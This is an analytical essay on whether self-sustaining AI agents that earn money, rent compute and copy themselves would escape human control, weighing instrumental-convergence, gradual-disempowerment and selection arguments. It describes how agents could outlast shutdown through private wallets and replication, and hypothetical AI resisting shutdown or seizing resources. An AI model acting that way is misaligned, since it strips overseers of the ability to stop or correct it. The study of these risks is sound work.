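# Self-sustaining AI and loss of control: the argument and the case that resource limits keep such systems governable

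## The claim, the reply and the terms they depend on

An artificial intelligence (AI) system runs on computers, and somebody has to buy or rent them, pay for the electricity and replace the parts that fail. At present, this is usually a company or person who wants the system to do something and who can stop paying. A self-sustaining AI system would obtain what it needs to keep running without such a sponsor, for example by earning money online and spending it on computing power.

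Some writers argue that once a system can do this, even in part, its builders will soon lose the means to control it. Others reply that the system would still depend on money, chips, electricity and repair, so whoever manages their supply could still limit or stop it. Neither side has a founding text, and much of the disagreement comes from writers using "self-sustaining" and "control" to mean different things.

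### How an AI system runs

Most of the discussion concerns systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A trained model consists of an enormous collection of stored numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model, and copying the weights costs very little compared with training. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes computing power for every piece of output, so the expense continues for as long as the model is working.

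An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act as well as answer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that browse the web, write and execute code, and call on outside services, sometimes over long periods with little human intervention. Most people who use agents don't own the hardware. They either rent machines from a cloud company, which can start a new one within minutes of an automated request, or leave the weights with the model's developer and pay for inference as they use it. An agent that holds its own copy of the weights can move to any machine large enough to run them. If it buys inference from a developer instead, it can move its instructions and memory, but it stops working when the developer closes the account.

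### The claim in two strengths, and the reply

The strong form of the claim is that humans lose control of a system soon after it becomes partly self-sustaining, meaning that it can obtain some of its necessary inputs itself while others supply the rest. Qu and colleagues come close to this claim. They describe a "self-sovereign agent" that acquires and spends its own resources and needs no continuing human participation, so it may keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears. They call this arrangement "launch-and-detach" and consider it possible in the near term. But they place full detachment at the last of four levels, where an agent can cover its own costs, copy itself and modify its own tools. Their argument therefore supports the strong claim only if the later levels quickly follow the earlier ones, and they concede that there is still little evidence of agents supporting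 themselves for long in realistic conditions.

The weak form is that each step towards self-sustenance removes one lever, meaning something a person can withhold or change to alter what a system does. It includes no forecast about timing, and it is much easier to defend and less alarming than the strong form. An agent that earns enough to cover its running costs will not stop when its sponsor cuts off funding, but the company that owns the machine it runs on can still switch the machine off. Someone can accept all of this and still believe that enough levers will remain for the foreseeable future.

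Those who make the reply accept that levers can disappear but deny that they all disappear together. They argue partly that a system has needs which other people must meet, and that those people can ration what they provide. A fixed monthly budget, for example, caps how much an agent can do, whether or not anybody understands what it is doing. They also recommend regular exit points, planned moments at which an activity stops unless someone decides to continue it. A system that nobody is watching would then halt instead of running on.

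Whether a developer keeps such control can depend on how an agent holds its money. Qu and colleagues consider a developer who releases many copies of an agent that all draw on one shared wallet. The developer can hinder every copy at once by emptying that wallet, but loses this power if each copy has its own. Qu and colleagues expect designs that send profits back to the developer to appear first, which mildly supports the reply. In one of those designs, however, each copy pays its running costs from a private wallet and passes on only the surplus, so the developer would receive income but have no shared wallet to empty.

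### Four ways for a system to sustain itself

"Self-sustaining" can mean at least four things, and a system may manage one without the others.

The most modest sense of "self-sustaining" is running without supervision. An agent may work for days without anyone approving its steps while a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. Qu and colleagues put such agents at their first level and call termination trivial, because the sponsor can halt the process or revoke the passwords. But a sponsor who has stopped watching may not learn that there is anything to halt.

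An AI system breaks even when its expected income covers the cost of running it. It also needs a way to hold money, and Qu and colleagues point to cryptocurrency wallets, where whoever has the secret key controls the funds and no bank has to verify a customer's identity. But an agent that covers its costs may still run on one machine or depend on one account that requires a verified identity. Shutting down that machine disables the agent, however much money it has.

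An agent can escape that weakness if it can replace its own copies. It rents a new machine, transfers its keys, instructions and memory, and resumes work there. The line of copies can then continue even if any single copy is shut down. Whether it does depends on how quickly new copies start compared with the takedown rate, the share of running copies that other people shut down in a given period. Qu and colleagues imagine the agent paying for its new machines out of savings, but a program can also spread without earning anything, as computer worms have done for decades.

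Maintaining the physical base is far more demanding. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) uses "self-sufficient" for a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, which would require mines, chip factories and robots to run them. None of the four levels described by Qu and colleagues comes near this. Even their "fully self-sovereign" agent, which also adapts its methods when platforms try to shut it out, rents machines that people build, power and repair. It has no sponsor but still depends on these suppliers, and much of the dispute is about whether they can control it as a sponsor could.

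### What it means to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens regardless, and a lottery winner doesn't control winning, because it happens by luck.

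On their account, control has four requirements. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when they fail. Second, there must be a working control loop, in which someone or something repeatedly senses the situation, decides what to do and intervenes. Third, the controller needs enough variety of response, an idea they take from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that a regulator must be able to counteract whatever disturbances its surroundings produce. In their thermostat example, the room gets cold if the heater is too weak for a blizzard, or if the heater is powerful but the thermostat takes a reading only once a year. Fourth, where the work passes through other people or subsystems, their goals must be sufficiently aligned with the goal they are supposed to serve.

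If a firm wants to be able to stop an agent within an hour of its starting to do damage, it needs a meter or log that reveals the damage and a person or program with authority to act on it. It also needs a supply it can cut off, and the response time, which is the delay between cutting the supply and the effect on the agent, has to fit within the hour. If the agent runs on rented machines, the firm also needs the cooperation of the cloud company, which may be earning money from the agent. The firm can fail to stop the agent in time if any one of these is missing. For example, cutting off a supply does little good if the agent already has a week's credit.

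Control in this sense does not require command over every action. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company whose drivers decide for themselves how to drive. The company still controls deliveries, because it sets routes, schedules and bonuses, and the parcels arrive. Whether someone is in control therefore depends on whose control is meant, at what level, and for what goal. In their notation, f(g, s) returns "yes" when a system s can reliably achieve a plausible goal g, and the answer may be "yes" for one goal and "no" for another. A firm might be able to reliably stop the copy of an agent on its own server but have no way to ensure that no copy runs anywhere.

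Chin and colleagues use "loss of control" more broadly than most participants in this dispute. Their sense includes cases where AI disrupts people's affairs and keeps them from getting what they want, even if no system has escaped anyone's control. The narrower sense, which is the one that matters for self-sustaining systems, is that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop a system. Official definitions are close to this narrower sense but differ in strictness. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It sets this beside the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that the system be outside *anyone's* control, with no clear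 path to regaining it. If a developer cannot stop an agent but a cloud company can, the developer has lost control of it, but this need not count as loss of control under the Report's definition.

Barrett and colleagues also distinguish active loss, where a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Writers who imagine a self-sustaining agent often picture active loss, in which the agent evades shutdown. Passive loss requires much less of the agent. If it pays its own bills, managers never see an invoice and eventually forget that it is running.

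### Dependence and control come apart

It is tempting to treat dependence on others as the same thing as being under their control. Two imagined organisations suggest otherwise.

The first is a profitable subsidiary that covers all its costs, sends money to its parent company every quarter and needs no financial support in return. It still does what the parent wants, because the parent appoints the directors, reads the accounts each month, sets the targets that determine managers' bonuses and can sell the business. None of these controls depends on a subsidy. Money still matters somewhat because, as Chin and colleagues observe of personal wealth, more resources widen the range of goals that one can plausibly pursue. A rich subsidiary may form goals of its own, but the parent has several ways of noticing and responding when it does.

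A public project can depend completely on its funder without the funder being able to steer it. Suppose the treasury pays for every hour of work on a new computer system for a tax office. Six contractors each understand part of the design, progress reports arrive months late, and nobody can get the project to produce what the tax office needs. The minister could cancel the project, but that is the only instruction the contractors would reliably follow. Cancelling would waste everything spent so far, so the minister renews the funding each year.

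Showing that an AI system pays its own way, or that it needs electricity, therefore does not settle whether people still control it. An electricity company that sells power to a data centre may not know which programs are running inside. Dependence on a market is also weaker than dependence on one person, since a buyer refused by one seller can go to another. A ​particular need gives people control only if someone can notice the problem, decide to withhold the supply, and do so before the system finds another source.

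The dispute is older than computers. In *Erewhon*, the satirical novel of 1872 that grew out of his 1863 newspaper article "Darwin among the Machines", Butler has a scholar consider the objection that machines cannot reproduce without people's help. The scholar answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover reproduces. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, worried instead about speed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, mentioned Butler's prediction and warned that when a machine acts faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose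 checkers program learned to beat him, replied in the journal *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". His reply fits the programs of 1960 better than it fits language models, whose behaviour comes largely from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Even for the programs of 1960, it doesn't answer Wiener's example, in which the factory has no will and does exactly what its owner asked, but the owner, who could have shut it down at any time in those six months, did not know that he needed to.

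## Why a system that sustains itself is said to escape control

Wiener's factory owner had a working switch and failed to use it. Writers who expect self-sustaining AI to escape control usually worry instead that the switch will no longer work, or that using it would do more harm than people can bear. Some base their argument on what a goal-directed system has reason to acquire, some on people's growing dependence on automated production, and some on natural selection among machines that build their own parts. These arguments assume different degrees of self-sustenance and different timescales, so evidence for one gives little support to the others.

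### The lost lever

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. As *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) retells the example, the AI has no motive to dominate anybody. But it could make more paperclips with more metal and machinery, and none if somebody turned it off, so it has reason to gather resources and protect itself, although neither is its goal. Philosophers call these instrumental reasons, meaning reasons to pursue one thing because it helps with another.

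Applied to a system that might sustain itself, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The system pursues a goal over time and plans how to reach it. (Empirical.)
2. Money, computing power and extra copies of itself help with almost any goal. (Largely conceptual, although whether they help with a particular task is empirical.)
3. The system can obtain them from sources that its overseers do not control. (Empirical.)
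4. Withholding something from a system does not stop it if it can get the same thing elsewhere. (True by the meaning of the words.)
5. Therefore its overseers can no longer stop it by withholding money, computing power or permission to copy.

This establishes only the weak form of the claim, that one lever has gone. Loss of control requires two more premises:

6. No other lever remains. (Empirical.)
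7. The system resists correction, and does so successfully. (Empirical.)
8. Therefore people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop it.

Premise 6 matters because the machine's owner may still be able to switch it off, and premise 7 matters because giving orders is another means of control. If an agent has plenty of money but stops whenever its developer tells it to, the developer controls it much as a parent company controls a profitable subsidiary.

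Bostrom applies the same instrumental reasoning to resisting shutdown as to acquiring resources. If shutdown would frustrate the AI's goal, the AI has reason to disable the switch. Gans counters with a 2017 model by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an AI may choose to leave the off-switch in a person's hands. The AI shares the person's interests and understands that she occasionally knows something it does not, so if she reaches for the switch, she has probably noticed a mistake. Gans points out that the AI defers only because the two have no conflict of interest. Premise 7 therefore depends on whether the system's goals diverge from those of its overseers, and paying its own bills does not by itself make them diverge.

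Bostrom doubts that a modest goal removes an AI's motive to acquire resources. Suppose the AI must make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be entirely certain that it counted correctly, so it can always raise its chance of success a little by building better instruments and counting again, and the counting could eventually consume everything. This argument applies to an AI that gives no weight to effort, but not to one that stops when it is 99 per cent sure or one whose designers count the resources it uses against its score. Gans's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which kind of AI developers actually build.

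Even a small income weakens a sponsor's ability to stop an agent by cutting off its money, because the agent's savings last longer. Suppose an agent costs $100 a day to run and has savings of $9,000. If it earns nothing, it stops 90 days after its sponsor cuts it off. If it earns $60 a day, its savings shrink by only $40 a day and it lasts 225 days. Once it earns $100 a day, it breaks even, and cutting off the sponsor's money never stops it.

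The full conclusion is harder to support, because a partly self-sustaining system still has outside suppliers, and premise 6 is true only if none of them can and will cut it off in time. The premises also don't support the word "quickly", because none of them includes a rate. An agent might take years to have its first profitable month, and how fast its copies could spread depends on how fast other people shut them down.

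### Reversed dependence

People can also lose control of a system because they need what it produces. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how this could happen in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, then let it replace their managers, because automated firms outpace their rivals. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, from mining through to manufacturing, forming what Critch calls a production web. Many people eventually realise that the web is working against their long-term interests, but by then they depend on its facilities for basic needs and cannot stop it. In the end the firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. No single AI seizes power in this story, and it matters little which company takes which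 step, since a competitor would have taken it instead.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the reasoning from firms to governments and culture. Their argument and Critch's can be combined like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose and partly because they cannot run without human work. (Empirical.)
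2. AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in almost all of that work. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
3. Organisations that keep people in charge will lose ground to those that do not. (Empirical.)
4. As the need for human work falls, people's power to steer falls with it. (Empirical.)
5. People will come to depend on automated production so heavily that stopping it costs more than they can bear. (Empirical. This comes mainly from Critch.)
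6. No remaining institution will correct the drift, because people who lose influence in one area lose it in the others too. (Empirical.)
7. Therefore people will eventually be unable to direct, limit or stop the systems on which they depend.

The first premise is easy to overlook because every economy so far has needed people. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and that payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent of output for over a century. People are therefore both the main buyers and the most expensive input. Consumers can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas all want wages, and they have money to spend because they do useful work themselves. Strikes also work because employers need people, and strikers would lose their leverage if software could quickly replace them.

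Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons for expecting managers to hand over authority even if they would rather not. A firm that has people check each decision will be slower than one that doesn't. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but face few equivalent costs for software. Finally, firms and students stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which explains much of how the dependence in premise 5 could arise. If a port stops training crane operators because it expects software to run the cranes soon, it will have nobody to operate them when it later wants to switch the software off.

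The sixth premise explains why people would not notice and use the law to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing workers will spend part of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion. A state that raises its revenue from AI profits also has less reason to represent citizens whose taxes it no longer needs. In one possible outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or state payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In another, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

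People may still control a system that would be very harmful to stop. A city could cut off its own electricity but never will, yet few people would say it has lost control of its power stations. It can still close one station for repairs, order cleaner fuel or cap prices. Premise 5 leads to loss of control only if the automated production is all or nothing, so that people cannot shut down or redirect a small part of it to see what happens. Critch's tightly connected web may be like that, but a collection of replaceable suppliers would not be. Which of the two develops depends partly on choices that firms and governments have yet to make.

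Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. They depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but he reads the history of technology as suggesting that people would organise, resist and sometimes reverse the trend. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and some people to react against it simply because they feel it is being forced on them. He argues that what matters is how people interpret AI, which may differ from its actual effect on them. He cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could likewise set off serious conflict before a takeover was possible.

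Jedlička is right that the outcome is less settled than premise 6 implies, but his criticism is a little too sweeping. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility of resistance but expect it to fail, for reasons that add another reinforcing loop. Jedlička offers historical analogies, which he describes as mainly heuristic, and his list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which would contribute to disempowerment. The disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes, boycotts and elections are powerful while firms and states still need workers, customers and taxpayers. Opposition that forms during that period may stop the disempowerment, but opponents who organize later will have much less to bargain with.

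The reversed dependence argument requires less self-sustenance from any one system than the other arguments in this dispute. It can hold even if every AI has an owner who pays for its electricity and has a legal right to turn it off. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, but their argument doesn't depend on this. It requires only that the automated economy as a whole become partly self-sustaining, to the point where it no longer needs much human labour.

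Kulveit and colleagues describe control being lost through an accumulation of small steps, and they give no timetable. They expect decision-makers to come under pressure soon and observe that societies have sometimes changed radically within years, but they do not claim that control would be lost quickly, nor does that follow from their argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many contributing agents and no single defining event. It places much of the remedy downstream, in managing how society absorbs AI and ensuring that people can meet their material needs. The absence of alarming events is itself a problem, because people who wait for a clear signal to intervene may never get one.

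### Selection among the parts

Systems theorist Forrest Landry argues that a sufficiently independent population of machines would become lethal to people whatever goals it started with. His theory is called substrate needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material something is made of. Remmelt Ellen, who regards Landry as his mentor, and Will Petillo have explained the theory in posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

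The theory applies to what Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, calls self-sufficient learning machinery. Such machinery learns, and it needs no people to operate, maintain or produce its components. Since every physical part eventually wears out, it must run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that make replacements. It is therefore less like one machine than like a population whose members keep changing. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, divides the argument into nine steps, while declining to judge whether it is true. In condensed form they are:

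1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings. (A general claim about physics and information.)
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent AI cannot foresee. (Empirical.)
3. Some of these effects make newly learned or newly built parts more inclined to growth than the AI intended. (Empirical.)
4. Selection favours such parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals. (Empirical, given variation that the parts pass on.)
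5. The control needed to hold this selection back exceeds the control that any system could have. (Landry and Ellen regard this as provable. Petillo does not prove it.)
6. Therefore parts that serve their own persistence gradually replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of silicon machinery and of carbon-based life are incompatible. (Empirical.)
8. Self-sustaining machinery has a competitive advantage over biological life. (Empirical.)
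9. Therefore the AI eventually destroys biological life as a side effect, regardless of its initial values.

Ellen divides the control loop into five operations that an AI would have to repeat: detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with a standard, and correct the difference. He argues that side effects would escape because each operation misses something and the gaps multiply. If, purely for illustration, each operation handled 90 per cent of the dangerous effects that reached it, the five together would handle only about 59 per cent.

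Some of that remainder will happen to benefit the parts that caused it. For example, a new version of the software that schedules a chip factory might, through some quirk, order slightly more of the chips it runs on. More copies of that version would then run, and they would order more chips in turn. Nothing in the machinery plans this. Bostrom's paperclip maker gathers resources because it works out that they are useful, whereas here parts become more common because they happen to bring about the conditions for their own production. Ellen presents this process as a hidden complement to instrumental reasoning.

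Inspection might make matters worse, because a filter that removes every harmful variant it detects leaves the undetected ones to multiply. Ellen compares these to *Toxoplasma*, a microscopic parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of cats. Cats then eat the rats, which lets the parasite continue its life cycle even though the rat is by far the more capable organism. Ellen adds that the comparison understates his case, because a growth-promoting part could help the rest of the machinery spread, and there would then be no reason for the machinery's defences to attack it.

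Machinery that changed the temperature, chemistry and other physical conditions around it to suit its own manufacture and operation would, on this view, gradually move them outside the narrow range in which people can live. Ellen gives the example that silicon melts above 1,400 °C, while finished chips run best when very cold. Human bodies burn at one extreme and freeze at the other.

### Objections to the selection argument, and the replies

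Readers of Petillo's post quickly identified step 5 as the crux, and one asked for a link to the proof. Ellen answered that the formal reasoning uses unfamiliar language and that readers must understand the premises before the proof can help them. He asked for patience and did not provide a link. Petillo had claimed only that the argument was plausible, and an intuitive case may be enough for that. Ellen makes the far stronger claim that the machinery would *necessarily* cause human extinction, and a proof that outsiders cannot see gives them no reason to accept it.

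Ellen distinguishes two results. The first is that nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below some acceptable percentage. The second is that the probability of extinction approaches certainty over time. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* argues for something like the first, that AI can become safer but never 100 per cent safe. Even if that is correct, the second does not follow. Engineers cannot guarantee that a dam will never fail, but this does not mean that every dam is bound to kill the people below it.

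The most substantial objection is about whether errors accumulate. A commenter on Petillo's post accepted that some error is inevitable but pointed out that people, though flawed, operate many complicated systems with very low failure rates. They work below the limits of the equipment and keep backups, so that small errors cancel out. The commenter argued that a more intelligent operator should do better. Petillo replied that an AI shaping world events would have much more to manage and would not share people's dependence on a living environment. Ellen agreed that backups work well in aeronautics, where the code does not change constantly, but questioned whether they would work for software that keeps rewriting itself on hardware that keeps changing.

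Another defender of the theory in the same discussion cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight because somebody had not put in the bolts and somebody else had not checked. This happened despite regulators, company procedures and the lessons of two earlier crashes. The case shows that small errors can combine to defeat several layers of control, but not that they must keep combining until the whole system fails, which step 5 requires.

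In a comment on Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, a reader suggested that large numbers of copies could continually check one another's software and deactivate any that had become corrupted. With enough checking, the commenter argued, almost no corrupted copy would survive until the end of the universe. Ellen replied that such methods work for flipped bits, which have a definite correct value, but not for vaguer faults such as a neural network's false statements or the interactions within an automated industry. This is a fair point about the difficulty of recognising errors. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file, can show that the file has changed but not that the original will have bad effects. Still, step 3 depends on plenty of variation, and the mutual checks would remove one source of it.

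The same commenter argued that deliberate engineering already works much faster than selection. Ellen agreed that it is faster but argued that it accounts for less. People designed cameras far faster than evolution produced eyes, he wrote, but a camera does not clean or heal itself. Selection acts through every physical interaction between a thing and its surroundings, while a designer attends only to some of them. Neither side estimated how much attention would be enough. A gardener can keep down weeds without understanding every interaction in the soil, though the comparison is limited because weeds don't rewrite their own genes.

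Other readers asked why the machines would stay near people at all, when they could move to uninhabited planets or, if silicon was the problem, rebuild themselves from biological material. A commenter on *The Control Problem* also thought some kind of symbiosis was conceivable, since it has happened before in evolution, and concluded that Ellen had described a plausible scenario and not a logical necessity. Ellen replied that the suggestion about leaving Earth treats the outcome as a decision by robots, while his argument concerns physical effects that no robot tracks. On biological material, he said that machinery built like living cells would no longer be artificial in his sense, while standardised parts of any kind would face the same pressures as silicon. That reply preserves the theory but narrows its scope, because an AI able to change its substrate could then avoid those pressures.

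If the theory is true, a superintelligent AI that cared about people would presumably discover this and shut down before it became dangerous. A commenter compared such an AI to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will turn him into a monster at the next full moon. Landry objected that this assumes an AI that reliably cares about people, and he denies that such care can last. He added that an AI that found lasting care impossible might abandon it and pursue another goal. The commenter replied that Petillo had invited readers of the post to suppose a well-meaning AI. Petillo suggested that the answer depends on the stage of deployment. An AI still inside a laboratory could stop fairly easily by persuading its operators not to continue. If the AI had spread across the world, a shutdown order would remove the parts that obeyed it, leaving the parts that were hardest to stop.

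A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control*, a post that likens lasting control of AI to a perpetual motion machine, objected that this reasoning, if sound, might condemn humanity too, since human society also keeps learning, modifies its surroundings and cannot foresee the results. Petillo answers in his original post that people who ruin their environment ruin themselves, and that the experience of local collapses pushes them towards restraint. Machines on a different substrate would not be under that pressure. This is a real difference, but it makes the argument depend more on step 7, the incompatibility of needs, and less on limits of control in general. A machine population that needed breathable air and moderate temperatures could be just as uncontrollable but much less dangerous.

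*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introductory page, restricts the theory to "fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems that persist over time", which excludes systems that are only partly self-sustaining. The restriction makes sense because people who run chip factories do much of the selecting themselves. They build more of the chips that customers buy, and they keep the factories habitable for humans. Software that spreads on rented machines could still undergo selection, for instance in favour of copies that are harder to find. That would make the software harder to remove, but it would not make the planet uninhabitable.

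One reader suspected that the argument works only because anything possible happens in infinite time, but Petillo denied that it assumes infinite time. Ellen puts the relevant period at "decades to centuries" and reports Landry's estimate that selection would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem. That is very fast compared with the 3.7 billion years of evolution that preceded humans. Ellen explains that machines could reuse existing software, copy code while moving almost no matter, and build new hardware in days or months instead of raising offspring over decades. These are reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than we did, but they don't establish the 500-year figure, and Ellen shows no calculation for it. Even if the estimate is correct, it doesn't support the claim that builders lose control *soon* after a system begins to pay for itself.

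### An AI that limits itself

In Landry's argument, an AI cannot keep control of its own parts. Gans, an economist, starts from a similar problem but concludes, more reassuringly, that an AI might choose never to create the helpers it would need to seize power if it could not control them.

Gans's model uses a "jungle economy", from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which the strong can take everything from the weak. Each person has some resources and a strength from 0 to 1. Exercising power uses up no resources, and nobody can form an alliance. If an AI is stronger than everyone and can always use more resources, it takes everything. This result is trivial, as Gans acknowledges by omitting the proof, but it isolates the two assumptions behind the paperclip story, superior strength and an unlimited appetite for resources.

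He then assumes that a new AI has strength 0 and must spend resources to become stronger. If it spends *c(y)* to reach strength *y*, it takes everything held by people weaker than *y*. It will keep going until it can overpower everybody if, at every level, it gains more by overtaking the next person than it spends. Suppose, for example, that resources are spread evenly and total 1. If *c(y)* is *y*²/3, the extra spending per unit of strength never rises above two thirds, while the extra gain is always 1, so the AI takes everything. If *c(y)* is *y*², the extra spending reaches 1 when *y* is one half. The AI stops there, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property.

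The AI also has to build up its power in steps, taking resources from the weakest first and using them to become strong enough to take from the next. This is a precise version of the argument that people lose a means of control over an AI that sustains itself. It shows that a motive to acquire resources doesn't determine how many an AI will pursue, because that depends on how much it must use up to gain power.

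Gans says that a control problem exists when somebody switches on an AI and three things are true: their interests differ, the AI wants more resources than that person and everyone weaker hold, and the AI is the stronger of the two. Nothing in this definition requires the person to be human. He adds two assumptions about how an AI improves itself:

- An AI can improve only by employing other AIs that have specific goals of their own.
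- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

From these he proves that an AI that does not specialise in gaining power will never activate one that does. If the paperclip maker activated such a specialist, the specialist would use everything it could get to gain more power. It would soon be strong enough to take the paperclip maker's wire and use that too, leaving the paperclip maker with no paperclips instead of some. The paperclip maker foresees this, so it does not activate the specialist. It can safely activate a research specialist, which cannot seize anything and has the same reason not to activate a power specialist. The AI therefore stays weak and gets its materials by voluntary trade.

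Gans thinks the paperclip maker could not avoid the danger by programming its helper to hand over everything it seized and then stop, for the same reason that people find it hard to write safe goals for AI. The helper could never be certain that its work was finished or that nobody would need it again. It would therefore have reason to keep running and gathering power, using resources that its creator wanted for paperclips.

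The result fails if an AI can become more powerful without creating a separate entity. Gans calls this an integrated AI, one that evolves as it learns while keeping its original goal, and he accepts that the paperclip catastrophe then returns. He leaves open whether such an AI is possible and recommends the question to AI researchers. Copying may also get around his assumptions. If an agent starts a second agent with the same weights and instructions, the new one has no specialised goal that obviously conflicts with the first. A thousand such copies might together do what Gans supposes only a specialist can do, but his model excludes them because it contains a single AI and rules out alliances.

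Gans's argument also depends on a superintelligence that understands all the implications of improving itself and is patient enough to act on the danger it sees. The people in his story switch on an AI even though they recognise that it might escape them, so recognising a control problem evidently doesn't always prevent one. An AI that was only moderately capable, or that feared losing out to a less cautious rival, might make the same mistake.

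Gans's model does not include time, so it cannot be used to support or refute a claim that control is lost quickly. It also doesn't depend on the AI being fully self-sustaining, because it addresses whether an AI will seize what others own. An AI that earns all its money honestly satisfies Gans's conclusion, but it may still have escaped the sponsor who hoped to stop it by cutting off its funds. Gans infers that an AI that only trades cannot make people worse off. On ordinary economic assumptions, that is true of a single voluntary exchange between two parties. But Kulveit and colleagues describe how a long series of such exchanges could leave people with little to sell and little influence, without anyone taking anything by force.

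Gans ends by stressing that control of resources is a key to limiting the harm AI might do. He also suggests that property rules may be self-enforcing, because an AI gains more from their protection against stronger AIs than it could by breaking them. If so, these rules would restrain theft but not an agent that keeps within the law. If the law let the agent own its wallet, they would also protect that wallet from the agent's sponsor.

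## Earning enough money to keep running

An agent that owns its wallet still stops when the wallet is empty. To keep running, it has to do work that somebody will pay for, spend the money on computing power, and use that computing power to do more work. In the version that Qu and colleagues describe, customers pay into the agent's cryptocurrency wallet. The agent then buys inference and server time from companies that accept cryptocurrency, and saves some of the money for weeks when it earns less.

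Qu and colleagues require four properties of a self-sovereign agent:

- **Operational independence:** it can use tools, run programs and deal with online services while nobody supervises it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it can obtain and spend enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or restart itself elsewhere, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
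- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its methods and tools when its surroundings change.

The four levels add these properties one at a time, in order, so an agent reaches level 2 when it can pay for itself. It still needs income at the later levels, because each new copy also needs a machine.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues place the start of level 2 at the point where

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

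Here R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is the revenue it can expect on average. C_op is the cost of operating over the same period, which has five parts:

- C_inf is the cost of inference.
- C_tool is the cost of outside tools and services, including other companies' models.
- C_cloud is the cost of renting servers and storage.
- C_tx is the cost of fees on cryptocurrency transactions.
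- C_retry is the money wasted on failures and repeated attempts.

The formula has no separate term for marketplace commissions, refunds or the effort spent on unsuccessful bids, all of which a real agent would have to account for.

Suppose a job pays $50 if the customer accepts the work and nothing otherwise, and each attempt costs the agent $4 in inference, tools and fees. The agent breaks even on its attempts if it succeeds 4/50 of the time, or 8 per cent. If it succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, it earns $1.25 per attempt on average and loses $2.75. If it succeeds 15.8 per cent of the time, it earns $7.90 and keeps $3.90. (These were the best scores on a test of freelance work in October 2025 and in mid-2026, though the prices here are invented.)

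The agent also needs a server to run on between jobs, assumed here to cost $1 an hour, or $24 a day. This is only a round number, because rental prices vary widely with the hardware. Qu and colleagues cite a similar figure from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to operate. If the agent makes ten attempts a day, the server adds $2.40 to the cost of each, and the break-even success rate rises from 8 to 12.8 per cent. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts with $1,000.

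| Success rate | Average result per attempt | Average result per day, after the server | How long $1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work at all | none | –$24.00 | 42 days |
| 2.5% | –$2.75 | –$51.50 | 19 days |
| 8% | $0 | –$24.00 | 42 days |
| 12.8% | +$2.40 | $0 | no fixed limit |
| 15.8% | +$3.90 | +$15.00 | savings grow |

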